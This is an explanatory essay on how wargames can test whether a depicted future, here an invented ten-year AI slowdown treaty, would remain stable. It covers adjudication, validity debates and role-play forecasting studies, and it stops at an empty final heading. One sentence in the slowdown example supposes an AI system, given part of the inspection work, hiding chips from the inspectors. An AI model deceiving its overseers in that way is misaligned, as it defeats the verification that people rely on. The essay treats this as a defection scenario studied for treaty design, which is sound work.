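# Wargames as tests of strategic stability: what they can show and how they mislead

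## What is a wargame, and how could one test whether a future would hold?

A wargame is a simulation of conflict or competition in which people play the parties, and their decisions shape the events they must respond to next. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) traces the practice to the Kriegsspiel of the 1820s, in which officers used tables and dice to determine what a cannon did to a line of infantry. Armed forces, governments, universities and businesses all run wargames now, some of them on subjects other than war. In *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us*, Sabin (2021) mentions companies that model their competition with rivals for profits and market share.

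Such games can test whether a depicted future would last. A depicted future is a description of a world some years ahead, including its powers and agreements. Players take the roles of the states and firms in that world, and the organizers watch whether anyone breaks the agreements or attacks. Several groups have already done this with futures shaped by advanced AI.

### What separates a wargame from its neighbours

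Peter Perla, an American wargame specialist, published the usual definition of a wargame in 1990, and the staff who run games at the US Naval War College still use it. *War Gamers' Handbook*, by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, gives it as a model or simulation of warfare that uses no real forces, unlike a field exercise, and whose events both affect and depend on the decisions of players representing the opposing sides. Perla later loosened the wording because "opposing sides" suggested two players head to head. By 2007, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Definitions*, he had settled on a simulation in which "the flow of events shapes and is shaped by decisions" of one or more human players. That change matters for any future with more than two parties.

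A wargame also needs human players to make the decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* classifies an activity as computer-assisted analysis, not a wargame, if an automated system makes them. A computer simulation can run thousands of times overnight, but its programmer has already fixed how each side chooses, or with what probability. Game theory has a related limit, because the theorist lists the players, their options and their payoffs before working out what rational players would do, and no player can take an option the theorist left out. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to found nuclear strategy, wrote that even a rigorous analyst cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling valued games because a human opponent can think of some of these things.

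Surveys use real people, but each respondent answers alone and nobody responds to their choices. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022), which encourages political scientists to use wargames, emphasizes that wargame players, by contrast, interact with one another and face the consequences of their decisions. Scenario writing is even less like a wargame than a survey is, because its author decides for every actor, including the ones whose thinking the author understands least.

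Much of what is now called wargaming is the tabletop exercise, a game of usually a few hours that people play by discussion around a table with a facilitator. Many tabletop exercises are emergency drills in which colleagues discuss who would phone whom, and Sabin complains that many so-called wargames are just large unstructured discussions. He reserves the word for games in which different groups play roles with conflicting aims and someone settles the results of their choices, so that the game moves through unscripted rounds. But Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of the political scientists' paper, told the Hoover Institution that when she began collecting old games for its archive, she found that her neat academic definition didn't match what people had historically called wargames. Sabin's two conditions are still the sensible minimum for testing a depicted future, because players have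 no reason to cheat unless their aims conflict, and they don't find out what cheating brings unless their choices have consequences.

### What it means for a future to hold

The vocabulary comes from nuclear strategy. If one side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, firing first may bring a real advantage. Each side knows this, and each knows that the other knows it. In a bad enough crisis, two governments could go to war because one judged waiting riskier than striking. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, credits Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* with the first full account of this problem. The remedy is weapons that survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, so that striking first gains nothing.

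The standard definition came from this. In *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, Kurita states it as two conditions: neither side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike in a crisis, and neither has an incentive to expand its nuclear arms. Strategists call the first crisis stability and the second arms race stability. Acton regards them as one phenomenon at different speeds, since a state that fears for its weapons may fire them within minutes, disperse them within hours or build more over years. In one of his cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned in 1962 that the Americans had studied a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. The news seems to have helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba.

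People have never agreed on how broadly to define strategic stability. Some use the term for the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, others for generally peaceful relations. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that analysts also increasingly judge cyber weapons and AI by whether they are stabilising. The natural extension to any arrangement among states, firms or AI systems is to call it strategically stable when no actor able to upset it has sufficient reason to do so. An actor defects when it departs from the behaviour assigned to it in the depicted future.

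Acton would object to so broad a definition, with good reason. He reserves the term for moves that a state makes because it fears its adversary will use nuclear weapons first, since different motives need different remedies. Weapons that are harder to destroy and better crisis communications reassure a state that fears attack, but they do little about a weak state that threatens nuclear use because it would lose a conventional war. Motives matter in the same way for any agreement. One party may defect because it suspects the others are about to, and another because it would come out ahead whatever the others did. Better inspection might completely reassure the suspicious party, but it would restrain the other only by raising the chance of getting caught. So a game report that records a defection without the reason for it omits an important part of the finding.

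### A ten-year slowdown

In an invented example, States A and B lead the world in AI, and each is home to one leading firm, Firm A and Firm B. All four agree to slow the development of advanced AI for ten years. The agreement caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a single system. Inspectors count chips and visit data centres, and the firms report every large training run. In the depicted future, these arrangements last the full ten years.

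A state defects if it runs a secret training programme, obstructs the inspectors, warns its own firm before a visit or sabotages the other state's data centres. It also defects if it withdraws, even if the agreement has an exit clause and the state gives proper notice. Withdrawal in year four may be legal, but it counts as defection because the future being tested is one in which the slowdown lasts ten years.

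A firm can also defect by training past the cap, keeping undeclared chips, filing false reports or moving the work to a country that never signed. Lobbying for a looser cap does not count as defection, because the agreement doesn't forbid it. Neither does building power stations that will be useful in year eleven, though the other side may well see that as preparation and act on the suspicion. If the parties hand part of the inspection to an AI system, that system also becomes an actor with its own assigned behaviour, and it defects if it hides chips from the inspectors.

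### One game, from scenario to debrief

The most useful guide to playing such a game is still *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985). In a free-form game, the players write their moves in ordinary prose, and people judge the results without a rulebook. Jones worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and had a small supporting role there when Schelling developed this type of game in the mid-1950s.

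The control team, which some practitioners call the white cell, runs the game and decides the results of the players' moves. It starts by writing an opening scenario and a fact book listing what each side has. The slowdown game might open in year three, when State A has just elected a government that campaigned against the agreement and a site in State B is drawing more electricity than anyone can explain. Jones insists that the opening problem have at least two reasonable answers, since otherwise the control team has already made the decision for the players. He also advises setting the scenario only six months to two years ahead, so that players can draw on what they know, but a game about a ten-year agreement among AI powers looks further ahead than that.

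The players then divide into teams, each in its own room so that the others can't overhear. Jones recommends at least three or four people on a team and no more than about fifteen, because at twenty some hardly contribute. Four teams play the two states and the two firms. The control team plays everyone else who matters, which here would be the inspectors, the allies, the chip makers, the press and both intelligence services.

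Now the game clock stops and the teams argue. At the end of the period, each team hands in a paper with its orders to the agencies it controls, its public and private messages, and any conditional orders. State B might publicly invite the inspectors in while privately telling Firm B to move a cluster of chips before they arrive. Because both messages are written down, the analysts can find secret defection even if the other players never do.

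Somebody must next decide what the moves achieve, and this is adjudication. Do State A's spies notice the missing chips? Epstein summarises the Naval War College's three methods:

- In rigid adjudication, rules fixed beforehand settle it. A table might give the spies a 30% chance, and someone rolls dice.
- Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the same table, but the lead adjudicator may change or overrule the result.
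- Free adjudication rests on the adjudicators' professional judgement.

Adjudicators may rule in private or in discussion with the players, and in a matrix game the players agree on how likely each action is to work. Jones wanted no dice in free-form games and thought the control team should choose plausible outcomes that served the purpose of the study. But Sabin points out that umpires who pick the most likely result at every step produce a history that is far too average, since over enough events some unlikely ones are almost bound to happen.

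After that, the control team moves the clock forward and writes each team a new account of the situation, limited to what that actor would plausibly know. For example, State A may read that its spies found nothing. Then the cycle begins again. Jones's usual game had three or four cycles, each taking the players three to four hours and the control team as long again, so a whole game took about 18 to 32 hours. Four moves spread over the whole slowdown would each cover two and a half years. Governments have occasionally run larger games. In the American Sigma games of 1964, about Vietnam, officers and senior officials met every day for two weeks and sent recommendations to a second group of players that included the director of the CIA. The control team decided how well the bombing worked and how the public reacted.

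The game ends with a debrief, in which the teams discuss what they did and why, and what they think would carry over to the real case. The record depends a good deal on who takes notes. Schneider told the Hoover interviewer that the reports of the 1960s drew on stenographers' verbatim notes, whereas a modern report is more often a polished summary for the sponsor, with little of the raw record behind it.

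### Teaching games and analytic games

The same wargaming procedure is used for both teaching and analysis. A teaching game is meant to educate its players, while an analytic game is run for someone else, who hopes to learn from the players' decisions. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, RAND's Goldhamer and Speier (1959) claimed both benefits for their games, which they said offered education and a way to test strategies before they were tried in real events.

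Most games do some of each, which is a problem only when someone counts their results as evidence. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, a review of the political scientists' paper, observes that a designer who wants players to leave more worried about nuclear escalation may build a very different game from a researcher who wants to know whether cyber attacks affect nuclear use. In a slowdown game for diplomats, for example, the control team might make the agreement collapse in the second round because the diplomats need to practise handling a collapse. The game could be excellent practice, but running it ten times would produce ten collapses and no evidence about whether the agreement would survive.

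### From the players to the real actors

Analytic games lend themselves to the simple inference that if the players defected, or kept their word, the real actors would do the same. Practitioners disagree about whether a game can support such a forecast at all, but anyone who makes one relies on two separate steps.

One step is to establish what caused the result within the game. Firm B's team cheated, and the analyst attributes this to weak inspections. That may be right, but the team may instead have misread the fact book, or one forceful player may have wanted to see what would happen. Internal validity is the degree to which a game supports the claim that a particular cause, rather than some other, produced the result. The best way to get it is an experimental wargame, which researchers run many times while varying one condition. If half the groups play with strict inspections and half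 with lax ones, and cheating is much more common in the lax groups, inspections probably made the difference.

Jones doubted that free-form games could be compared in this way. Players who return for a second game have learned from the first, while new players bring different ideas. NATO Allied Command Transformation also lists as a limitation that no two wargames turn out alike. Social scientists usually deal with such variation by randomly assigning many groups to the conditions, so that individual differences average out. A single game with four teams is too small for this. Larger studies are possible but slow. Schneider's series on cyber weaknesses and nuclear command ran for three years and used 580 players in about 115 teams.

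The other step is to apply a game's result to the outside world. External validity is the degree to which the result holds there. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that wargames start with an advantage here, because they absorb their players, can recruit people close to real decision-makers, and make them face opponents and consequences. Tecott accepts that this may make a game more lifelike than a survey, but argues that the game can still fall well short of a cabinet meeting with millions of lives at stake. She adds that a finding may depend on the particular chain of events that opened the game. For example, players who cheat after a hostile election in State A might not have cheated without one.

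There is also a trade-off between the two kinds of validity. A rich, absorbing game played by former ministers is hard to repeat forty times with only one thing changed. A game simple enough to repeat that often, with students playing State B from a two-page brief, may isolate the effect of inspections cleanly but leave open whether any government would behave like the students.

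## Can a wargame predict, or does it only give insight?

Most professional wargamers think a game cannot predict the future and is valuable for the insight it gives. Bae (2020) writes in *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* that games may not predict the future but can better equip people to face an uncertain one. The Atlantic Council (2020) quotes a practitioner who is terrified when people claim to have learned something "from the outcome of the wargame". If the majority view is right, nobody should run a game about a slowdown to find out whether the slowdown would last. But wargamers disagree about what an insight is, and some think a game can do considerably more than provide one.

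### Rubel's account of valid knowledge

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) gives the most careful version of the insight view. Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, starts from the idea that people solve problems by building simplified mental models of their surroundings, and that a model is valid if it matches those surroundings closely enough to help. He assumes that decisions can change what happens, since otherwise aids to decision would be useless. Some decisions are therefore better than others, and someone who understands the situation will choose better than someone who guesses. Valid knowledge is predictive to that extent. But thousands of accidents beyond anyone's control also shape a war, so a good decision can still end in defeat, and Rubel concludes that a game "can never be truly predictive".

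The two statements are compatible because knowing what can cause an event is different from knowing whether it will happen. If State A knows that long notice before inspections tempts firms to cheat, it can write a better treaty without knowing whether Firm B will cheat in year four. Rubel describes what a game provides as "indicative". At its best, a game indicates what could happen in a situation and which causes might lead to which effects. Whoever uses the result must then judge whether the real conditions resemble those of the game.

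Rubel bases this on the work of John Hanley, whose 1991 dissertation sorted problems by their indeterminacy, meaning what we don't know about the starting conditions or the effects of our actions. The slowdown treaty has examples of all five of Hanley's kinds:

- With no indeterminacy, the analyst knows everything relevant and can calculate the answer. An engineer who knows how many chips Firm B runs, and how much power each draws, can work out the site's electricity use.
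- With statistical indeterminacy, we don't know the starting conditions but do know their odds. Rubel's example is a search for a submarine whose likely position the searchers calculate from intelligence. Inspectors looking for hidden chips in twenty warehouses would face the same problem if they had good figures on past hiding places.
- With stochastic indeterminacy, we know the starting conditions, but chance affects what follows, like a roll of the dice. The inspectors enter the right warehouse with a scanner that has a 90% chance of detecting the chips.
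- With strategic indeterminacy, the outcome depends on the independent choices of two or more players. The inspectors can visit one of two sites this month and Firm B can hide its chips at either, so each side's best choice depends on the other's.
- With structural indeterminacy, people understand important parts of the problem so poorly that they can't state it in any of the other four ways. Hanley includes the perceptions, beliefs and values of the decision-makers here. Nobody can list everything that State A's new government might do on discovering a secret training run, let alone put odds on each response.

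Hanley calls wargaming a weakly structured tool for weakly structured problems. Rubel concludes that "we war-game because we must", but also warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage". The lack of a better tool is a good reason to run a game about a treaty that nobody has signed, but it gives little reason to believe the result, because people may understand a problem so badly that even the best available tool does poorly on it.

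Some of the most solid findings in his article are ones people could have checked without a game. In a homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally. In another game, the players discovered that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. In both cases, the game only got the right people to notice facts about real procedures and budgets. Four teams in the slowdown game, each searching the treaty for its own advantage, might similarly notice that it sets no deadline for admitting inspectors, which would be true whatever else happened in the game.

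### The value of having played

Perla and McGrady (2011) argue in *Why Wargaming Works* that a game's value lies in the experience of playing it. Both worked at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), an American research organisation. They argue that people who read a story briefly believe it, before a slower mental process separates fact from fiction. Readers do less of this sorting when they don't need to act on the information. Players do have to act, by taking on a role and making decisions in it, so they come away with something closer to a memory of real events, which Perla and McGrady call synthetic experience. In one experiment they use as support, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he had been the first president. They admit that this experiment "doesn't prove much".

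They therefore want designers to worry less about how likely events are and more about what the consequences would be like. A minister who has spent a day as the leader of State A, with a suspicious power reading and two hours to respond, should cope better with a real crisis even if it takes another form. By their own account, games have an uneven record of preparing people for real events. They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but a Federal Emergency Management Agency game in July 2004 doesn't seem to have helped the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina.

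All this is a good argument for using games to teach, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a given future would be stable, because a game might prepare ministers well for a collapse that would never happen.

*Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* (Ellison and Shepherd, 2024) treats a wargame as an immersive thought experiment in which players form a mental model of the situation and base their decisions on it. A decision gives valid insight if it faithfully reflects the player's model, whether or not it succeeds. By this definition, a perfectly valid slowdown game would reveal what the four teams believe about how states and firms behave, but the analyst would still have to find out whether those beliefs were correct.

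### Art or science?

Other wargamers want games to meet the standards of social science. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Five theoretical challenges for analytical wargaming* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) that the profession had improved its techniques but still had to settle what it can know through games, and how. Compton, an analyst in the office of the US defence secretary, was harsher in *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming* (2019), complaining of million-dollar games whose findings amounted to "Cyber will be very important in future warfights". Participants said they had learned a great deal but couldn't name anything that most of them hadn't already known. Many results also proved unsound once analysts checked the assumptions.

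Compton's department developed its own alternative. A six-month study might use five purpose-built games and play 20 to 30 sessions under rigid rules, while other analysts ran models to test the games' assumptions. He reports that these studies directly affected war plans and weapons purchases. This suggests that officials believed the results, though it doesn't show that the results were correct.

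Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, go further and ask for experimental wargames. They object that people use one-off games designed for exploring a problem to answer specific questions, such as whether hypersonic missiles make a nuclear first strike more likely. They and their colleagues have run an experimental wargame on low-yield nuclear weapons and published its manual so that others could repeat the work. They still regard designing an absorbing game as an art.

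Practitioners Perla, Ewell and colleagues (2019) answered Compton within a fortnight in *Rolling the Iron Dice*. One contribution to the debate in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, held that defence leaders must set the requirements for a game and that contractors are in no position to do it for them. Sepinsky (2021), in *Is It a Wargame?*, objected to the idea that more detail is the key to a better game.

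McGrady made the broadest defence, in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming*. He wrote that games are about understanding and not knowledge, and that they are messy, unrepeatable events unless someone has painstakingly designed them as experiments. If that made them worthless, he argued, there would be no point in trying to understand real wars, which are just as messy and unrepeatable. He would add rigour after the game, using other methods. CNA's *The Cycle of Research* (2021) sets out the same division of labour, in which players discover questions in wargames, analysts explore them, and exercises with real forces show the practical limits. In McGrady's example, players think of a new way of operating and analysts find that it could work with some changes. Aviators then try it in the air, run out of fuel and report that extra tankers would fix the problem.

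The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Neither thinks that one ordinary game can establish a cause, but they differ over whether to repeat the game or test its ideas by other means. The answer depends partly on the subject. A navy can test a game's ideas about aircraft by flying them. The parties to an AI slowdown treaty could likewise hold an exercise to see whether inspectors find hidden chips, but no exercise would show whether a government would decide to hide chips eight years into the treaty. Researchers studying what people would choose often have little evidence to draw on other than history and more games, which strengthens the case for repeating games.

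Wargamers also disagree about whether analysts can combine the results of different games. Rubel warns against counting how often an event happens across games. In his invented example, the same type of warship sinks in two games. One game tested how well the ship could defend itself, but in the other the umpires sank ships on purpose to see how the players' command system handled the reports. An analyst who added up the losses would learn nothing reliable about the ship. Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, replies that case studies also differ in period, culture and participants, yet social scientists have established methods for testing hypotheses with them. Murphy argues that any game can count as evidence for or against a hypothesis, even if it proves nothing. He is right in principle, but an analyst first has to check whether the players or the umpires caused the event,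 as Rubel's example shows.

### Four kinds of claim

Much of this dispute comes from the word "prediction", which people use for four different claims:

- A forecast is about what will happen. For example, the slowdown will collapse in year four.
- A frequency claim is about how often something would happen if the same situation came up many times. Of a hundred such slowdowns, thirty would collapse.
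- An effect claim is about what changes that frequency. Surprise inspections would make collapse less common.
- A possibility claim is about what could happen at all. Firm B could train past the cap on chips in a country that never signed.

A single game is weak evidence for a forecast. The whole story it produces can be unlikely even when each step is the most probable one. If four developments each have a 60% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all four is only 13%. An analyst could predict just that the slowdown will collapse somehow, but one game is still only one case. Researchers have scored role-players' decisions against what real parties did, and those results are a better guide to forecasting than any argument about method.

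One case is also almost no evidence of how often an outcome occurs. After one collapse in one game, the usual 95% confidence interval for the collapse rate in games of that kind runs from 2.5% to 100%. Nine collapses in thirty games would narrow it to between about 15% and 49%, but this range would still apply only to games with the same fact book, rules and sort of player. If the fact book makes cheating look easier than it is, all thirty games will share that error.

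A single game can support an effect claim a little better, because the teams record their reasons. Rubel suggests treating the game as artificial military history and studying it as the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz studied campaigns, by establishing the facts, tracing effects back to causes and evaluating the means. If Firm B wrote in its notes that it moved its chips because the inspectors gave three days' notice, the notice period is a plausible cause. Murphy calls this reasoning abduction, which means choosing the hypothesis that, if true, would best explain the evidence. But the team might have found another way to cheat if the inspectors had come unannounced, and only games with surprise inspections can test that.

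A single game is best suited to showing that something can happen, since one example is enough. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of the Japanese Combined Fleet played through its plan. During the game, someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question because the whole plan depended on surprise. The Americans did ambush them. The question was useful even without an estimate of how likely an ambush was. Rubel thinks it should at least have led to wider searches in the area where the American carriers might be waiting.

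### An insight can be false

Even when a wargame's result is called an insight, anyone who acts on it is relying on a claim about the world that may be wrong. McGrady writes that a game can show that the enemy may target your logistics, but not how many tons you need to unload at the port each day. The claim about logistics only describes what could happen, but an officer who moves a supply depot because of it still needs it to be true.

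Players' absorption in a game can make a false lesson stick just as well as a sound one. Perla and McGrady criticize Dark Winter, a two-day game in June 2001 about a smallpox attack on the United States. Former governors and other senior figures took part, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, a rate that Perla and McGrady consider wrong and that made the epidemic practically unstoppable. Nunn later told Congress that the country was unprepared and that the players had been desperate. The country may well have been unprepared, but the players' desperation owed a lot to the assumed infection rate. Other exercises later applied some of Dark Winter's assumptions to other diseases.

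A large Naval War College game in 2000 went wrong in a different way. The players struck first and won decisively, and the game's report praised the computer networks that let commanders decide faster. But the players could do this partly because the small group playing the national leadership had approved everything quickly, under pressure from the game's directors. Rubel, who was watching, thought the quick approval unrealistic enough to invalidate the lesson about networks. The approval was a game artefact, a product of how the organisers ran the game.

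Compton's cyber example has the opposite fault. It's hard to imagine a war that would prove it false, so it gives a planner nothing to act on. An analyst who wants to use an insight should first restate it as one of the four claims, because each needs different evidence. "Inspections are crucial" could mean that a slowdown without inspections will fail, that more inspections would reduce cheating, or merely that a firm could cheat if nobody looked.

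### Finding a way to defect, and not finding one

Suppose that in the third round of the slowdown game, Firm B's team sets up a shell company, rents chips in a country outside the treaty and trains past the cap without being caught. The game has shown that someone in Firm B's position could think of this route. But the control team decided whether it worked, so somebody now has to check whether that country really has enough chips and whether the payments would appear in records that the inspectors can see. If the route passes these checks, the people drafting the treaty should close it, even if the rest of the game went badly.

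Strategic stability depends on whether anyone has enough reason to defect, so the route doesn't show that the slowdown would fail. Firm B may not have enough reason if discovery would ruin the company. In the game, a team with Firm B's aims did choose to cheat, which is some evidence about motive, but those players weren't risking a company.

If the game reaches year ten with every promise kept, the organisers still can't conclude that no route to defection exists. Perhaps nobody thought of one, or a team saw one and decided against it. The control team may have blocked a move that would work in reality, or left out the actor who would have made it. Perla and McGrady call one source of such gaps the sanitary fantasy, the assumption that nothing can go wrong and nobody will misbehave. Their example is the abuse of Iraqi prisoners by American troops at Abu Ghraib, which damaged the United States'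 standing in the Arab world. American designers of a game about the war could hardly have imagined it. Having experts play the enemy doesn't fully solve this, because their own view of the world limits them too. Officials from State A might expect State B to cheat but never consider that their own government could do it first.

Chance also affects what a game reveals. If players find and use a route in one game out of five, there is an 80% chance that it won't appear in a single game, and about an 11% chance that it won't appear in any of ten. If only a chip engineer would spot the route and no chip engineer ever plays, running more games won't reveal it.

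A game in which nobody defects is stronger evidence that an agreement is stable when people have tried hard to break it. The organisers could recruit treaty lawyers, chip engineers and former inspectors, give them a week and pay a reward for any workable way to cheat. If they found none, there would probably be no easy way to cheat. But the game would show only that, in a week of searching, this group found no method that the control team would accept.

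## How often has role-play matched what people really decided?

Researchers can test role-play as a forecasting method on disputes that have already ended. Each player decides as an assigned party to the dispute would. If players who don't recognise the dispute reach the same decision as the real parties, they have in effect forecast that decision. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tried this with six real disputes and compared role-play with two other forecasting methods.

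### Six disputes in disguise

Each player read a description of one role, then an account of the dispute, and joined a group with one person for every role. In a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, for example, two players were managers, two were union negotiators and one was a mediator, who stayed out of the talks until the others asked for help or half an hour had passed. The groups talked until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. Then they picked the decision on a printed list that best matched their own. Most of the players were students. Each group made only one forecast, so the 933 players produced 158 forecasts.

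Another 290 people read about the same disputes and made 207 forecasts by picking the decision they thought most likely, a method Green calls unaided judgement. Another 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts, taking as long as they liked. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision. The chance column shows the expected score from picking from the list at random.

| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play (number of forecasts) |
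|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 (14) |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets, over a sales scheme | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 (12) |
| American football players and club owners, over revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 (10) |
| Steel company managers, over buying new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 (17) |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 (22) |
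| Drug company board, over its policy on the drug Panalba | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 (83) |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 (158) |

Role-play beat chance and unaided judgement in every dispute, and it beat the game theorists in all but the Panalba case. The averages give each dispute equal weight, which is sensible because Panalba accounts for more than half of the role-plays.

Panalba also differs from the other cases because all its players were company directors with a common purpose, and nobody played the patients or the regulator. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, therefore left it out. Without Panalba, the game theorists' accuracy fell to 28%, no better than chance, while the accuracy of role-play stayed at 61%.

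Role-play did worst on the artists' protest. The government gave in to the artists, and only four of the 14 groups forecast this, though nine others chose a similar decision.

### Three more disputes, and some experts

Two commentaries, one by Erev, Roth and colleagues and one by Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might forecast other kinds of conflict more accurately. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, responded by adding three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. Ten groups of students role-played each one.

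In an employee's grievance about her pay grade, 60% of the role-plays and 43% of the game theorists' forecasts were right. In a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, the figures were 40% and zero. In a dispute between Iraq and Syria over water, they were 90% and 75%. Across the eight disputes other than Panalba, the role-plays were right 62% of the time. The game theorists and the students using unaided judgement both scored 31%, and random guessing would score 28%.

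Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, police educators and conflict managers, how accurate each method would be. Respondents tended to expect game theorists to do better than student role-players, with median guesses of 50% and 40%.

Experience didn't help the game theorists either. Those with at least five years in the field were right 29% of the time, against 38% for the rest. In his doctoral research, Green also tested 41 conflict experts. They were right about a third of the time when they relied on their own judgement and 45% of the time when they worked systematically from similar past conflicts, still well below the students who acted out the roles. An experienced diplomat's opinion on whether State B would cheat on the slowdown treaty may therefore be less reliable than it sounds. But Green's experts worked only from a disguised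 summary, whereas a diplomat may know State B well.

Armstrong attributes these results to the realism of role-play. Role-players actually respond to each other, while someone who only reads about a dispute has to imagine each side's response and every response that follows.

### What might be wrong with the 62%

The 105 role-plays covered only eight disputes, and having more groups play the nurses' dispute would tell us little about takeover battles. The eight weren't a random sample, and Green suspects he may have favoured disputes that were easy to find information about. If they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for role-play's average accuracy would run from about 45% to 79%.

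The ranking of the methods is more certain than the figure. Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two were equally good, that would happen by luck only once in 256 times. To check whether any one dispute was responsible for the original result, Armstrong dropped each in turn, and role-play kept a large lead every time.

The lists made the task easier than real forecasting because they offered only three to six options, one of which always represented the real decision. Green acknowledges that he and Armstrong compiled most of the lists after the disputes were over, so they already knew which outcome to include. For a treaty that doesn't exist yet, nobody can be sure that a list includes the real outcome.

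Even with a list of options, deciding what counted as a match took some judgement. Green asked five people to compare the options with what had really happened, and in three of the eight disputes most of them thought no option matched completely. In the water dispute, one objected that the "correct" option implied Iraq would get enough water, which wasn't in the real settlement. Role-play's lead doesn't depend on strict matching, because it also led when the five people rated the options for usefulness from zero to ten. Its forecasts averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1.

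Some of the matches were players' guesses about what their group would have decided, which they wrote down if the group ran out of time. Green held one session of the nurses' dispute with people who had relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. After an hour and a half, neither of the two groups had agreed on anything. Both then picked the real settlement as the likely result, which counted as a correct forecast.

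The briefs are another worry because a writer who knows the outcome may tilt them towards it without noticing. Armstrong says he made up details in the Panalba brief to make it obvious how extreme the case was. Green took more care with the nurses' dispute. Members of the real negotiating team tried out his material, and the principal negotiator thought it fair. People who read about the same disputes without acting them out scored barely above chance, so the briefs can't have given the answers away, though they could still have influenced the people who had to act on them.

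Another concern is possible bias among the researchers. Armstrong and his colleagues had collected 119 of the original 158 role-play forecasts. Before the reviews came in, Armstrong told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with any substantive concerns. Armstrong then published the commentary that judged the study sound. He discloses all of this, and also considers whether the researchers' hopes could have influenced the participants. He replies that people in experiments mostly want to look good, which should have helped the game theorists because Green was going to publish their names. A simpler reply is that players who didn't know the real decision could hardly have aimed for it.

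Independent replication would settle most of these doubts. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that his critics' concerns didn't threaten his conclusion and said it would be valuable for supporters of game theory to repeat the work. Armstrong had asked for the same thing. In 2005 Green still found only his own and Armstrong's research comparing the accuracy of these methods. He also conceded that he had no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models, so he had tested the theorists more than the theory. That weakens the comparison between role-play and game theory but doesn't affect role-play's own score.

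### From a pay dispute to a treaty

Only one of the nine disputes was between states. In 1975 Syria started to fill the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which cut the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia called them to talks. The players had to decide whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Nine of the ten student groups chose the release of water, which is what happened.

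That is encouraging, but the game theorists also did better on this dispute than on any other except Panalba, and half of the students using unaided judgement got it right too. The dispute ended peacefully, so it can't show whether role-players would have forecast a war. If students in role-plays tend to settle whatever the dispute, that alone would have given them a good score here.

Role-players don't always settle, though. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley, which ended with the contract cancelled. Unaided judgement gave that outcome a 12% chance, while role-play gave it 42%. On a simple right-or-wrong score both methods were wrong, because both rated an agreement as more likely, but the role-plays gave a much better reason to prepare for a breakdown.

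The slowdown treaty differs from all these cases in a more basic way. Each dispute came down to one decision the parties already knew they had to make. The treaty would last only if two states and two firms kept making the right decisions for ten years, some in secret and some under leaders who haven't been elected yet.

Role-play might be good at forecasting a single confrontation within the treaty, such as a week of talks after inspectors find undeclared chips at Firm B. For that kind of forecast, the organisers should use many groups and take the most common result, which was right in seven of Green's eight disputes. But these studies don't justify assuming that a game about whether the whole treaty would last has a 62% chance of being right.

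### The Pacific war and the kamikazes

Evidence about conflicts between great powers comes mostly from history. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, made the most famous claim for wargames. He said people at the Naval War College had played the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks.

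*Moulding War's Thinking*, an article on training Australian Army officers, quotes Nimitz and explains how the games worked. The college staff gave Japan different strengths and weaknesses in each game, so students had to discover what their opponent could do as they played. The article praises this as a way of teaching officers to adapt, but acknowledges that the games never fully represented Japan's actual strategy, tactics or capabilities.

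The games varied so much that it's hard to treat them as forecasts. If each game has a 5% chance of containing something like a given event, a hundred independent games have a better than 99% chance of containing it at least once. Before the war, nobody could have told from the games how Japan would act. Nimitz's remark is good evidence that the games prepared officers for many possibilities, but not that the games were accurate predictions.

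Like the kamikazes, Japan's Long Lance torpedo surprised the Americans, as Curry (2020) points out in *Professional wargaming*. Its range was comparable to that of a cruiser's guns, but the Americans didn't realise this until 1943 and attributed the hits on their cruisers to submarines. Curry blames poor intelligence, since game designers can't include a weapon they have never heard of. Designers of a game about AI several years from now have the same problem.

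### Errors in professional games

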